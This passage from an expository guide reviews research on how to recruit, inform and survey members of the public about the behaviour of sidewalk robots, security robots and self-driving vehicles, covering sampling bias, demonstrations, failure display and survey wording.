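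Marcu and colleagues' study of security robots shows how much an open invitation can miss, even when researchers choose carefully among the people who respond. They advertised on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, including in neighbourhood and walking groups, and used a screening survey to pick a varied sample. In the summer and autumn of 2020, they interviewed 17 people in the United States remotely, showing them photographs of an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street, each edited to include a security robot about five feet tall.

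None of the participants had knowingly met a security robot. Women in the study expected to feel safer around one than around a human guard, because they thought a robot wouldn't harass them. Other participants feared the robots would target Black or homeless people, and some said seeing one would make them think the area was dangerous. People were more willing to accept surveillance in places like airports than in residential neighbourhoods.

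But none of the 17 participants was Black or over 64, and 13 were under 35. Marcu and colleagues suggest that recruiting online may be the reason, and think undocumented immigrants were probably missing too. So the fears about how robots would treat Black people all came from people who were not Black. Those fears may be well founded, and the interviews took place during nationwide protests over police violence, but an organiser would still need to ask Black residents what they think. Quotas alone wouldn't have solved this, since researchers can only fill a quota with people they can reach.

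Online panels are quick, but organisers now have to ask whether a person wrote the answers. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) paid 250 Americans to answer a survey about drones and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. The share of respondents who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers couldn't confirm individual cases. They found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific users whom they had asked not to use it. AI use matters most when people are nominating behaviours, because they usually do so in writing and a chatbot's suggestion isn't evidence of what the public wants.

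Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, detected AI agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in at most 1% elsewhere. Prolific funded the study and hasn't let outside researchers test its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters. The Prolific-funded study also found that careless humans were a bigger problem than AI agents, and that panels that recruit their own members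 gave the best data.

Targeted recruitment can reach people whom the other methods miss, as Han and colleagues' study did, but where researchers recruit affects whom they reach. *Adolescents’ Perceptions of the Role of Social Robots in Civic Participation*, by Kaipainen, Jarske and colleagues, reports suggestions from 24 young people in a Finnish city on how robots could help citizens take part in public life. The researchers recruited them at an event for young people interested in the city's decisions. The event attracted adolescents who were unusually interested in local politics, but probably not robot enthusiasts in particular, because it wasn't about robots.

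### Recording experience with robots

People who volunteer for robot studies often know more about technology than the public does. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra, 2023) reviewed 827 studies from the leading conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. Only 72 explicitly described participants' use of technology. Of those, 58 included frequent or fairly expert users, and only 14 included novices, infrequent users or non-users. Only 18% of the studies reported anything about disability. With so much unreported, it is uncertain who the participants were overall.

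The bias arises because researchers recruit at their own universities, often among engineering students, and because an advertisement about robots attracts people who like robots. Organisers can reduce the bias by advertising the study as one about the street or the station. Marcu and colleagues did this in part, leaving the word "security" out of their invitation but keeping "robots", and their participants' attitudes to robots were mostly neutral.

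Organisers should also measure what bias remains, and record enthusiasm for technology separately from experience with robots. In *Effects of Faults, Experience, and Personality on Trust in a Robot Co-Worker* (2017), people who had never interacted with a robot rated one as more intelligent than experienced people did, but enthusiasm for technology made no significant difference to that rating. General attitudes to robots can still matter. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), participants proposed questions for a robot and rated how important it was that the robot could answer them. These ratings correlated modestly with those attitudes, at about 0.3.

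Researchers have no standard way to record experience. Seaborn and colleagues found scales with three, five and seven points, as well as yes-or-no questions, which makes studies hard to compare. *Charting Visual Impression of Robot Hands* (2022) used a clearer scale, whose steps were no experience, having seen robots, having interacted with them, having built or programmed them, and doing so frequently. Of its 160 participants, 23 had no experience, 65 had seen robots and 57 had interacted with them. But a scale like this assumes that each kind of experience includes the ones below it, so a programmer who has never shared a sidewalk with a robot would score higher than a street cleaner who works around one every day.

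Separate questions avoid this. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asks which types of robot people have used, how often they use robots, how much they know about them and how acceptable they find them, and doesn't combine the answers into one score. Its questions are about use, however, so a study of bystanders needs others. An organiser could show a picture of the type of robot in question and ask:

| Experience | Question |
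|---|---|
| Seen | Have you seen one of these in person, only on a screen, or never? |
| Passed | In the past month, how often have you passed one in a street or building? |
| Used | Have you ever ordered from one or given it an instruction? |
| Worked with | Has your job ever involved working near one, or operating, repairing or programming one? |

Organisers should ask these questions before showing any video or demonstration, because either would give people some experience of the robot. If they record the answers separately, they can check whether people who pass robots every day want something different from people who have only seen them on a screen.

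Such comparisons need enough people in each group. If 1 person in 11 has seen a delivery robot, as in the 2025 American poll, a random sample of 345 would include about 31 who have. The margin of error for that group could be as large as 18 percentage points, so an organiser should recruit extra people from streets where robots already run. Even then, a difference between the groups wouldn't prove that experience changed anyone's mind, because people on those streets may also be younger, richer or more used to crowds.

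## Showing people what the robot does before asking

People who have never met a robot may picture very different machines when they answer a question about one. Showing everyone the same photograph or demonstration gives them the same robot to think about, but it also limits what they can notice. For example, they can't hear the robot in a photograph, and they won't see it break down in a well-rehearsed demonstration.

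### From a written description to a working robot

Researchers mostly use six kinds of stimulus. In general, each one in the table is more realistic than the one above it, costs more per participant and reaches fewer people.

| Stimulus | What it conveys | What it leaves out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The situation, and facts nobody can see, such as who owns the robot | Size, speed and noise, which readers have to imagine | Almost nothing |
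| Picture | Shape, and size if a person stands beside the robot | Movement and sound | A few hours of editing |
| Video | Movement, approximate speed, some sound | Bulk, true loudness, any reaction to the viewer | A robot for a day or so of filming, then very little per viewer |
| Simulation or virtual reality | The view from inside the scene, and sometimes a robot that reacts | Physical risk, and any fault nobody programmed | Programming or special filming, plus equipment |
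| Robot steered by a hidden operator | Real bulk, sound and presence | The mistakes the robot's own software would make | A robot, an operator and a site for every session |
| Autonomous robot | All of this, including whatever goes wrong that day | Rare failures, and what the robot is like after months | Engineers, safety staff, insurance and permission to operate |

The best stimulus depends on the question and isn't always the most realistic one. *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings* (2024) describes short written scenarios as good for conveying complex situations, and pictures and videos as good for showing how a robot looks and moves. A resident deciding whether a company may keep the robot's camera footage learns little from watching the robot drive past, but a paragraph can explain who stores the footage and for how long. Text is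 nearly useless for judging a warning sound, and even a video can't convey how loud the sound is, because viewers set the volume themselves.

Researchers can use a hidden operator to steer a robot and show behaviour that no software can yet produce, and some have tried this in city squares. The robot looks so real that it can mislead people. An operator can tell from a glance whether a pedestrian has noticed the robot, so participants may approve of a more perceptive robot than the one they will eventually get. An organiser can reduce this problem by showing the operator only what the robot's sensors detect and by setting fixed rules for how the operator responds.

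### Video compared with a live robot

Video is the usual compromise, so it matters whether people give the same answers about a filmed robot as about a real one. *Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* (Woods, Walters and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 15 people at a British university. Each sat in a mock living room while a robot brought a TV remote from the front, the left and the right. Each also watched a film of the same scene in which an actor sat in the chair and the camera switched to the actor's point of view as the robot came close. Half saw the film first.

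The table shows how often people gave the same answer both times. The last column, calculated from the counts in the paper, is the agreement expected if a person's two answers were unrelated.

| Question | Same answer live and on video | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which direction do you like most? | 58% | 44% |
| Which direction do you like least? | 85% | 74% |
| Is the robot too slow, about right or too fast? | 87% | 47% |

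The film was a good substitute for a live trial when people judged the robot's speed. Their favourite direction of approach on film matched their live choice little more often than expected by chance, but the film may not be the cause. Woods and colleagues explain that people had no strong preference between left and right, so some would probably have changed their answer between two live trials too. Film and live answers about whether the robot stopped too close, too far away or about right agreed 60% to 80% of the time, depending on the direction.

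Both live and on film, 77% of participants liked it least when the robot came from the front. The researchers had expected people to prefer this direction, where the robot was always visible, and would also have learned from the film alone that they were wrong. But only 15 people took part, and 11 of them were computer science researchers or students of artificial intelligence, so the study is weak evidence about people who are new to robots.

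*Vid2Real HRI* (Hauser, Chan and colleagues, 2024) is a larger and more recent comparison, carried out partly outdoors. The researchers showed 385 people online videos, filmed from a pedestrian's viewpoint, of a robot that needed help getting through an exterior door. The robot behaved in four ways, and viewers rated how socially intelligent it seemed and how willing they would be to help. The researchers then repeated two of the behaviours with a real robot and 26 people, each of whom met only one version, and the results confirmed the online findings. With about 13 people per version, the test could detect a large difference between behaviours, but it couldn't establish that video and real life produce the same ratings.

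Video seems good enough for choosing between behaviours that differ clearly. It is less reliable for setting an exact limit, such as how close a robot may come, and for situations in which the robot and the person respond to each other. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) cites research on babies, who interact happily with their mothers over live video but become distressed when the video is a recording, because the mother no longer reacts to them. The researchers therefore avoided using video for scenes that normally require interaction. Sidewalk encounters often require it too. A viewer can't step left to see whether the robot steps right, so video is poorly suited to asking who should give way.

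The main attraction of video is that it can reach many people. Woods and colleagues' largest live study at the time had 28 participants and took about two months. But many video studies are also small. *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of research on robots that move like animated characters, counted 22 live studies with 778 participants and six video studies with 402, of whom 273 came from a single online study. The median video study had 30 participants, hardly more than the median of 23 for live studies.

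### What people prefer once they experience it

Experiencing a behaviour can reveal preferences that people would have described incorrectly. Self-driving cars provide an early example. Engineers often assumed that a car should copy its owner's driving, so that aggressive drivers would get aggressive cars. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 15 students, using a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen.

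The students first drove a 9.6-mile virtual route. In a later session they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs, and changed the scenery and the order of events so that they wouldn't recognise it. After each part, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

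Participants tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own, but they believed the style they preferred was their own. The style they thought was theirs had little relation to how they had driven.

If a survey had asked these students whether a car should drive the way they do, many might have sincerely said yes. But a company that copied their driving would have given them a car they found too aggressive. Watching them drive would have led to the same mistake as asking them, because the way they drove didn't necessarily show how they wanted to be driven.

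Most of the students were under 25, and a projection screen can't reproduce the feeling of hard braking, so the size of the effect in real cars is uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about programming robots to pass people at the distance pedestrians leave each other. Someone who squeezes past strangers on a station platform may not want a robot to do the same. An organiser can show people several passing distances and ask them to choose.

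### The Great Self-Driving Exploration

The most thorough test of how experience changes public opinion also used vehicles. The Department for Transport's *The Great Self-Driving Exploration* (2023) covers fieldwork in England between June and October 2022, in rural Alnwick, the city of Manchester and the town of Taunton. The vehicles were a small shuttle bus that ran on roads and a two-passenger pod that ran on paths among pedestrians at about walking pace. A stationary delivery pod stood nearby.

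The researchers compared four groups with different amounts of exposure:

| Group | Number | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop participants | 177 core participants and 64 additional ones | Three weekly workshops, with rides in the second |
| Visitors | 450 surveys before the ride, 352 after | A ride only |
| Local residents | 750 by telephone before the trials, 750 after | At most, seeing or hearing about the vehicles |
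| National control group | 4,027 online | None from the project |

The core participants roughly reflected the population. Others came from groups that research often misses or that might have different needs, including teenagers, people over 65, disabled people and people who avoid digital technology. In the first workshop, participants discussed local transport and watched videos by experts. In the second, they rode in self-driving vehicles. In the third, they played a game in which they took roles such as council officer, manufacturer or head of transport at a disability charity and decided how to introduce the vehicles.

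The share of workshop participants who said they knew at least "a fair amount" about self-driving vehicles rose from 11% at the start to 82% by the end, including 14% who said they knew "a great deal", up from none. The share who saw more advantages than disadvantages rose from 33% to 51%, while the share who were unsure or wanted more information fell from 32% to 7%. People who had been undecided mostly formed positive opinions. Those who already had an opinion, positive or negative, tended to keep it.

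The department concluded that the ride did more than information alone to make people comfortable with the vehicles, but its figures make this less certain. Workshop participants' average comfort with using self-driving vehicles rose from 7.02 to 7.54 out of 10 after the shuttle ride, and from 7.09 to 7.57 after the pod ride. But it had already risen between the first survey and the ride. Before the workshops, these participants were less comfortable than the visitors, who averaged 6.57 just before boarding the shuttle. They therefore seem to have gained at least 0.45 points before they boarded, almost as much as the ride added. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the vehicles, because people filled in the pre-ride survey on the day of the trial.

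Visitors, who had not attended the workshops, gained more from riding. Their comfort with using the vehicles rose from 6.57 to 7.45 with the shuttle and from 6.72 to 7.63 with the pod. So information and experience may partly replace each other, with a ride adding less for people who have already learned about the vehicles. But about a fifth fewer visitors answered the second survey than the first, and those who disliked the ride may have been less willing to stay to answer it.

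Passengers also learned things on the rides that they could hardly have learned from a leaflet. The pod made sudden emergency stops, sometimes for pigeons, ducks and squirrels in Taunton, and heavy rain and puddles affected it in Manchester. Some passengers found the stops reassuring, while others decided that the technology wasn't ready. Participants also noticed that there was no dedicated space for wheelchairs and that the vehicles were quiet enough to endanger blind pedestrians. These observations bear directly on how a robot should behave among pedestrians and are arguably more useful to a designer than a half-point change in average comfort.

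About six months later, 140 of the 230 adult workshop participants answered a follow-up survey. They were less comfortable with the vehicles than at the end of the workshops, but more comfortable than at the start. The share who wrongly thought that British law already let vehicles drive themselves in limited areas under human oversight rose from 30% at the start of the workshops to 49% at the end and 72% six months later. The department suggests that people may have been thinking of trials like the one they had joined. Even so, the experience seems to have left many believing that self-driving vehicles were further along than they were.

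### Project Endeavour

A smaller British trial found a similar rise in approval. Project Endeavour's *Creating Safe Self-driving Services* reports that members of the public booked rides of about 20 minutes in a self-driving car in Greenwich, London, in August 2021. The share who agreed that self-driving vehicles would be safer than human-driven ones rose from 68.3% before the ride to 83.6% afterwards.

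Before they got into the car, the people who booked a ride were already more than twice as likely as respondents to the project's national survey to expect self-driving vehicles to be safer. Of the 2,491 people surveyed, 29.9% thought self-driving vehicles would be safer and 44.2% disagreed.

Many riders also didn't complete the second survey. The project reports 109 usable surveys from before the ride and 55 from after, although its percentages for the first survey fit a total of 139 better. If riders who agreed at the start were about 2.4 times as likely as the others to complete the second survey, agreement would have risen from 68.3% to 83.6% without anyone changing their mind. There is no evidence that this happened, but ruling it out would require comparing the same people's answers before and after the ride.

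On another question, the share who agreed they would feel safe using a self-driving vehicle tomorrow rose from about 52% to 62%, but the share who strongly agreed fell from 35.3% to 16.4%. A ride may reassure doubtful people but make enthusiasts more cautious. One passenger described the car as jerky and indecisive even on a short, planned trip.

The project also tried to reach people who couldn't come to Greenwich. It sent more than 2,500 simple virtual reality headsets, which worked with a smartphone and cost less than £5 each including delivery, to people who applied through Facebook. Only 73 answered the survey afterwards, which shows that sending out a cheap stimulus is easier than getting answers back. About 62% of them thought self-driving vehicles would be safer than human drivers, compared with 83.6% after the real ride. The difference doesn't show that virtual reality is less convincing,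 because different people chose to take part and the headset users weren't surveyed beforehand.

### Learning or persuasion

When approval rises after a demonstration, people may have learned something, or the organisers may have persuaded them. One way to tell is to ask whether an equally truthful but less flattering demonstration would have lowered approval. If so, the result depends on what the organisers chose to show.

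The Department for Transport's speakers warned participants about congestion, high costs and new kinds of crash, but some of the speakers worked for companies developing or planning to use self-driving vehicles. Participants also saw videos about the bus operator Stagecoach and the robotaxi company Waymo. The most influential fact was that human error contributes to most collisions. After hearing it, participants broadly took for granted that self-driving vehicles could make roads safer. But people's bad driving doesn't show that they would, because a machine that never gets tired can still make mistakes that a person would not.

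Some of the evidence suggests that the workshops did not simply persuade participants to favor the technology. The share who thought new technologies were all about profit rose from 13% to 22% during the workshops. Seeing a real robot can also lower people's opinions of robots, as it did in Carreno-Medrano and colleagues' workshop.

The presence of staff also complicates the results. In both British projects, someone on board could take over. Greenwich passengers said this made them feel safer, and one doubted they would trust the car without anyone there. Passengers were therefore rating a supervised vehicle, not the driverless service that companies hope to sell. People would likewise be rating a supervised machine if an engineer with a stop button followed a sidewalk robot.

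Volunteers are another source of bias. When the transport research company TRL (2017) surveyed attitudes to automated vehicles, 64% of its respondents came from a list of people who had registered their interest in a trial. The answers stayed positive when TRL left those people out, but everyone remaining had chosen to take an online survey. Before riding, 63% of the Department for Transport's visitors thought self-driving vehicles could improve local transport, compared with 24% nationally. The workshop participants were also more optimistic about technology than the public, even though the researchers had selected them for a range of attitudes. Measuring people's attitudes before and after shows where they started, but it can't show whether sceptics would have changed by the same amount.

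Novelty probably adds to the effect for a while. Some workshop participants wore headsets that recorded electrical activity in the brain, and the researchers used the recordings to estimate emotions. Estimated excitement was highest in the first five minutes of a ride and then fell. People in Manchester, who tried the shuttle before the pod, were less excited in the pod than people in Taunton, who tried the pod first. The headsets give only a rough measure of feeling, and the routes differed too, but a short demonstration mostly captures first impressions.

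Demonstrations that offer rides in self-driving vehicles treat people as potential users or consumers. Most surveys on these vehicles do the same, according to the Driverless Futures? project, which surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021. But bystanders in shared spaces need to find out what it is like to be in a robot's way, so a sidewalk robot demonstration should let people walk towards the robot, cross in front of it with a stroller and wait behind it at a curb ramp.

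### Putting failures into the demonstration

An organiser who shows people a robot on an ordinary day will usually show it working. Suppose a delivery robot gets stuck on one trip in 50. Someone who watches three trips has about a 6% chance of seeing it get stuck (1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.06), but on a street with 100 trips a day, it would happen about twice a day. A demonstration can therefore show each trip accurately and still mislead people about what living with the robots would be like.

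Organisers have to include failures on purpose, because people won't see them in a smooth demonstration. They could draw ordinary trips at random from the operator's records and add film of the problems that matter most to bystanders, such as abrupt stops, a blocked curb ramp or a robot sounding its horn at someone who can't move. They should also say how often each problem occurs and how long it takes someone to come and fix it. Without those numbers, a film of a stranded robot can make the problem seem worse than it is. If the operator won't release its records, organisers should tell participants.

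Who chooses the examples also matters. A company has reason to pick mild failures and an opponent to pick the worst. One solution is to let both propose scenes and have an independent panel choose among them, perhaps including a disabled pedestrian and a street cleaner.

There may be no neutral demonstration, but an organiser can measure how much the choice of demonstration matters by randomly dividing participants into three groups. One group sees only successful trips, another sees successes and failures and is told how often each happens, and the third reads a short description instead. Suppose 75% of the first group would allow the robots but only 50% of the second would. A single combined figure would hide the most useful result, that many people's support depends on how reliable the robot is. If the groups give nearly the same answer, the organiser can be more confident that it doesn't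 depend on the demonstration.

The same design can separate learning from persuasion if it includes factual questions, such as whether the robot can detect a white cane or what it does when its path is blocked. If approval rises but these answers don't improve, the demonstration has probably made people like the robot without helping them understand it. The growing mistake about British law shows that it is also worth asking again some months later.

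## Writing and running surveys about robot behaviour

Respondents to an online survey can't ask what a question means or give an answer the form doesn't allow, so the person who writes the questionnaire partly determines the results.

### Building a scenario survey

A scenario survey describes or shows a specific situation and asks what a robot should do in it. Suppose a city wants to know how a delivery robot should behave when it catches up with someone walking more slowly. It is better to describe one moment, with the robot two metres behind a pedestrian who hasn't noticed it, than to ask how robots should "treat pedestrians", which would lead each respondent to imagine a different encounter. The organiser can then list the features that might change people's answers, such as the width of the sidewalk (narrow or wide), the foot traffic (quiet or busy) and the pedestrian (an adult alone,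 a parent with a stroller or a person with a white cane). Combining these gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of the scenario.

The organiser should use every combination of features. If all the pictures of narrow sidewalks also showed a white cane, nobody could tell which of the two made respondents want the robot to wait. This also makes better use of a small sample. If 240 people each judge six versions picked at random, each version gets only about 120 answers, but the comparison between narrow and wide sidewalks draws on all 1,440.

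Respondents need behaviours to judge. The robot might stay behind a pedestrian until there is room, pass slowly, beep and pass, or ask the pedestrian aloud to move. Ranking these four always produces a winner, even if a respondent finds all of them unacceptable. Ratings would reveal that, but they often end in ties.

Kannan, Lee and Min (2021), in *External Human-Machine Interface on Delivery Robots*, recruited 152 people, mostly from a US university, to compare eight ways for a delivery robot to signal that it was moving forward, stopping or turning. For each manoeuvre, respondents watched animations of the eight signals in random order, rated the clarity of each from 1 to 7, and then ranked them all. They could use a text box to say if they liked two equally. Words on the robot's display scored higher than pictures for moving forward (5.8 against 4.74) and for stopping (5.32 against 4.45),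 although the researchers had expected pictures to be clearer. Since 82% of respondents had already used or seen delivery robots, newcomers might answer differently.

The list of behaviours should also include three ways of not choosing, because they mean different things:

- "None of these", with space to write an alternative, is for people who object to every option.
- "No preference" is for people who find several options equally good.
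- "Don't know" is for people who can't tell from the information given.

If the form lacks these options, people in all three positions have to pick a behaviour, and the organiser will count them as supporting it.

A pilot with a few people shows whether others understand the questions as the organiser meant them. Asking these people to explain what the robot in the picture is doing can uncover mistakes that their ratings would not reveal. A pilot also shows how long an attentive person needs to complete the survey. Kannan and colleagues' pilot participants took six to eight minutes, so the researchers discarded five responses that took less than five minutes.

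Many surveys also include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer. Zeng and colleagues removed 82 of 427 responses about cleaning robots, about a fifth, because the respondent failed at least one of two checks. Checks can also be built into the scenarios. In their kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues included a few patients whose lives a transplant would shorten by years, and discarded the whole session if a participant gave one of them the kidney. A robot survey could similarly offer a behaviour that nobody would want, such as driving into the pedestrian.

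Finally, the organiser should show a few scenarios twice, preferably ones likely to divide people, well apart and with the options in a different order. People in the kidney study changed their answers mostly on the controversial pairs, so repeating an easy scenario would reveal little except carelessness.

### A survey about carts in crowds

One of the most detailed surveys of how a machine should move among pedestrians is about an autonomous golf cart that carries passengers through shopping malls and airports. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) ran the survey on Mechanical Turk for *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments*. Of the 131 people in the United States and Canada who answered, 116 passed the attention check. The survey took 24 minutes on average and paid two dollars.

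The researchers randomly assigned about half the respondents to imagine being a pedestrian near the cart and the others to imagine riding in it. This let them compare the two perspectives without recruiting actual bystanders or riders. Everyone read that the cart could reach 9.5 miles per hour, saw photographs of similar carts and then considered nine situations, each sketched from above. In six of them, respondents rated how safe each behaviour would make them feel. In the other three, they ticked every option they preferred and explained why.

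| Situation | Behaviours offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cart overtakes one pedestrian | Overtake on the left or right, or follow | No clear preference between left and right |
| Cart meets one oncoming pedestrian | Pass on the left or right, or wait for the pedestrian to move | No clear preference between left and right; passengers felt safer passing on the right than waiting |
| Cart is stuck behind a pedestrian, with people on one side and pylons on the other | Pedestrians: move right, move left, keep walking or ignore it. Passengers: expect someone to move, or follow | Most pedestrians would move, usually to the right; most passengers would follow |
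| Everyone in a corridor walks the same way | Drive on the left, on the right or in the middle | Pedestrians preferred the left; passengers accepted either side but not the middle |
| Cart is behind a group walking the same way | Follow, or ask for a way through | Following felt safer |
| Pedestrian crosses the cart's path | Stop, slow down, steer around, keep going, or signal and keep going | Stopping and slowing felt safer than steering around; signalling made keeping going feel safer |
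| People in a corridor walk both ways | Follow those going the cart's way, or open a passage on the left, on the right or in the middle | Strong preference for following |
| Cart is about to turn | No signal, flashing lights, or its path projected on the floor | Either signal felt safer than none; passengers preferred the lights |
| Child is in the way | Stop and wait, or slow down and steer around | Stopping felt safer and seemed more intelligent |

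Respondents in the passenger and pedestrian roles disagreed most about the cart stuck behind a pedestrian. Passengers thought it should stay there, mainly because this was safest (22 mentions) and because the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way (11). Most of the pedestrians said they would get out of its way. When they explained why, they mentioned discomfort at being followed or the risk of being hit 13 times, letting a faster vehicle overtake seven times, and the cart's right of way only twice. Without these explanations, the researchers might have concluded that pedestrians were happy to yield. Respondents in both roles worried more about a cart approaching from behind than from the front or side.

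Passengers and pedestrians also differed on whether the cart should ask a group to let it through. Passengers rated asking as more dangerous and less appropriate than following the group, and said they would trust the cart less if it asked. Pedestrians hadn't expected the cart to ask, but their other answers to these questions showed no significant difference between asking and following. They felt less safe than passengers in both cases. The delivery robots that Cheon and Shin observed in Seoul routinely ask people to make way. People may mind this less because the robots are smaller than a golf cart, but the cart survey is a reason to ask respondents whether they mind.

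Golchoubian and colleagues concluded that people expect a cart in a crowd to follow traffic rules, even where there is no road. Respondents who wanted it on the left of the corridor mentioned 37 times that faster vehicles keep left or overtake on the left. But some who chose the right also cited a traffic rule, that vehicles keep right. The researchers suggest that people borrowed rules from the road because it was the most similar situation they knew. The sketches may have encouraged this, since a corridor drawn from above looks like a road. In Britain or Japan, where traffic drives on the left, the same reasoning would put the cart on the opposite side.

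The pandemic prevented the researchers from testing a real cart, and they acknowledge that the sketches conveyed little of its size or speed. The survey is most useful for the reasons people gave and for the large preferences, such as following a crowd instead of pushing through it. It may have missed other differences, because each role had fewer than 60 people.

### Letting respondents write the reasons

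Reading and sorting written reasons takes a long time, and a ready-made list of reasons has the same weakness as a list of behaviours. The ethicist Peter Danielson and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed a survey format, N-Reasons, in which respondents write the list themselves. Each person reads a short description of a robot, answers a question with yes, no or neutral, and then either votes for a reason that an earlier respondent wrote or adds a new one. Requiring reasons didn't reduce participation, although the developers had feared it would.

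Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos (2011), in *Survey-Based Discussions on Morally Contentious Applications of Interactive Robotics*, used the format with about 300 people. None of their nine questions was about robots in shared spaces, but the answers show what the format can do. These are four of them:

| Question | Yes | No | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should remote-controlled military drones carry lethal weapons in combat? | 35% | 53% | 12% |
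| Should anyone develop fully autonomous armed drones? | 9% | 81% | 10% |
| Should robots replace humans for some physical care of the old, such as bathing? | 66% | 7% | 26% |
| Should an autonomous train turn onto a side track to hit fewer people? | 34% | 22% | 44% |

Opponents of autonomous armed drones had different objections. In about 32% of the "no" answers, people worried that nobody could be held responsible for the machine's mistakes. In 28% they doubted that it would work well enough, and in 25% they objected on the principle that humans should always make life-and-death decisions. Better engineering might resolve the doubts about performance, but not the objection on principle. A plain "no" to sidewalk robots can likewise reflect either kind of objection.

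The neutral answers varied just as much. On the bathing robot, some people thought it should assist human carers but not replace them, while others said the person having the bath should choose. On autonomous drones, one respondent said that watching *Terminator 2* had biased them, and others wanted to know how the drone would pick its targets.

As more people took part, fewer wrote new reasons and more voted for existing ones. Moon and colleagues take this as a sign that the list was good enough for respondents, though not necessarily complete. Later respondents may also have found it easier to click than to write, which would favour reasons that appeared early. Running several separate lists is one way to check. Moon and colleagues ran three, for experts, the public and both groups together, and most of the popular reasons appeared in all three. But only the public's list included the idea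 that bathing robots should do no more than assist carers, so who takes part also affects which reasons come up. Respondents had volunteered through blogs, Facebook groups and mailing lists, so the percentages don't represent the public.

On the train question, adapted from the trolley problem, the most popular reason for answering "no" was that the train should stop. The most popular reason for staying neutral was that the train should have sensors that make it stop. People who gave these reasons were rejecting the question, and the format let them explain why.

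### How the options shape the result

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known survey on machine behaviour, gave people no way to reject the question. Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each session had 13 scenarios, and the site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

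Because each scenario varied several features at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates each feature's average effect across variations in the others. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The other strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. Respondents had weaker preferences for saving women over men, fit people over unfit ones and high-status people over low-status ones.

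Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the two-way choice had produced some of these preferences. They asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States simpler questions, each about one feature. A random half had to choose, for example, whether a self-driving car should kill men to save women or the reverse. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

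Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women. When a third option let people have the car ignore sex, 97.9% chose it, so at most 2.1% wanted the car to take sex into account. The forced choice showed only which way people lean when they have to pick, but the majority was large enough to look like strong support for a rule favouring women.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that the third option was unfairly attractive because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. An equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups. Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study, where the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, though some of that drop may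 be due to the different sample, Americans on Mechanical Turk. Even so, 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore sex.

The reply also included data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the midpoint meaning not at all. The midpoint was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, although about 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents had wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices, which may have kept some people's answers close to those choices. The three methods gave fairly consistent results on sex, but on age the public's view seems to depend on how researchers ask.

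A robot survey could go wrong in the same way if it asked whether a delivery robot on a crowded sidewalk should make way first for older people or for parents with strollers. Respondents who think it should make way for everyone would have to choose one group, and if most chose the same one, the organiser might program a priority that nobody had asked for.

### Permission polls and conduct surveys

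Governments and campaigners often want a single figure for public support, and a permission poll supplies one. The Greater London Authority, London's city-wide government, commissioned such a poll about self-driving taxis, *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026). The pollster YouGov asked 1,053 adult Londoners in June whether they supported or opposed these vehicles in the city "in principle". 42% opposed them, 29% supported them, 23% did neither and 6% didn't know.

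The poll's question about concerns is a little more relevant to how the vehicle behaves. Respondents could choose up to three concerns, and 48% chose the vehicle's ability to respond to unexpected situations, 41% road danger and 25% job losses. Better driving could ease the first two concerns but not the concern about job losses.

Surveys about how robots should behave often omit the question of whether robots should be allowed in the space at all. The cart survey, for example, did not include keeping carts out of the mall in its list of behaviours. An organiser who needs to know both should ask both questions, and could also ask people who oppose the robot whether any change in its behaviour would change their minds.

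The Driverless Futures? survey in Britain combined the two. It addressed people as citizens with a say in the future of transport, and not as possible customers. Respondents first wrote down what came to mind when they heard the term "self-driving vehicles", before the survey defined it or mentioned any benefits or dangers. They then answered more specific questions, and the same people sounded much more favourable in some answers than in others:

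| Question | Negative | Neutral or not sure | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| What first comes to mind? (own words) | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Should this technology be developed? | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Why or why not? (own words) | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| How would you feel about using the roads alongside these vehicles? | 55% | 20% | 26% |
| How would you feel about riding in one? | 58% | 18% | 24% |

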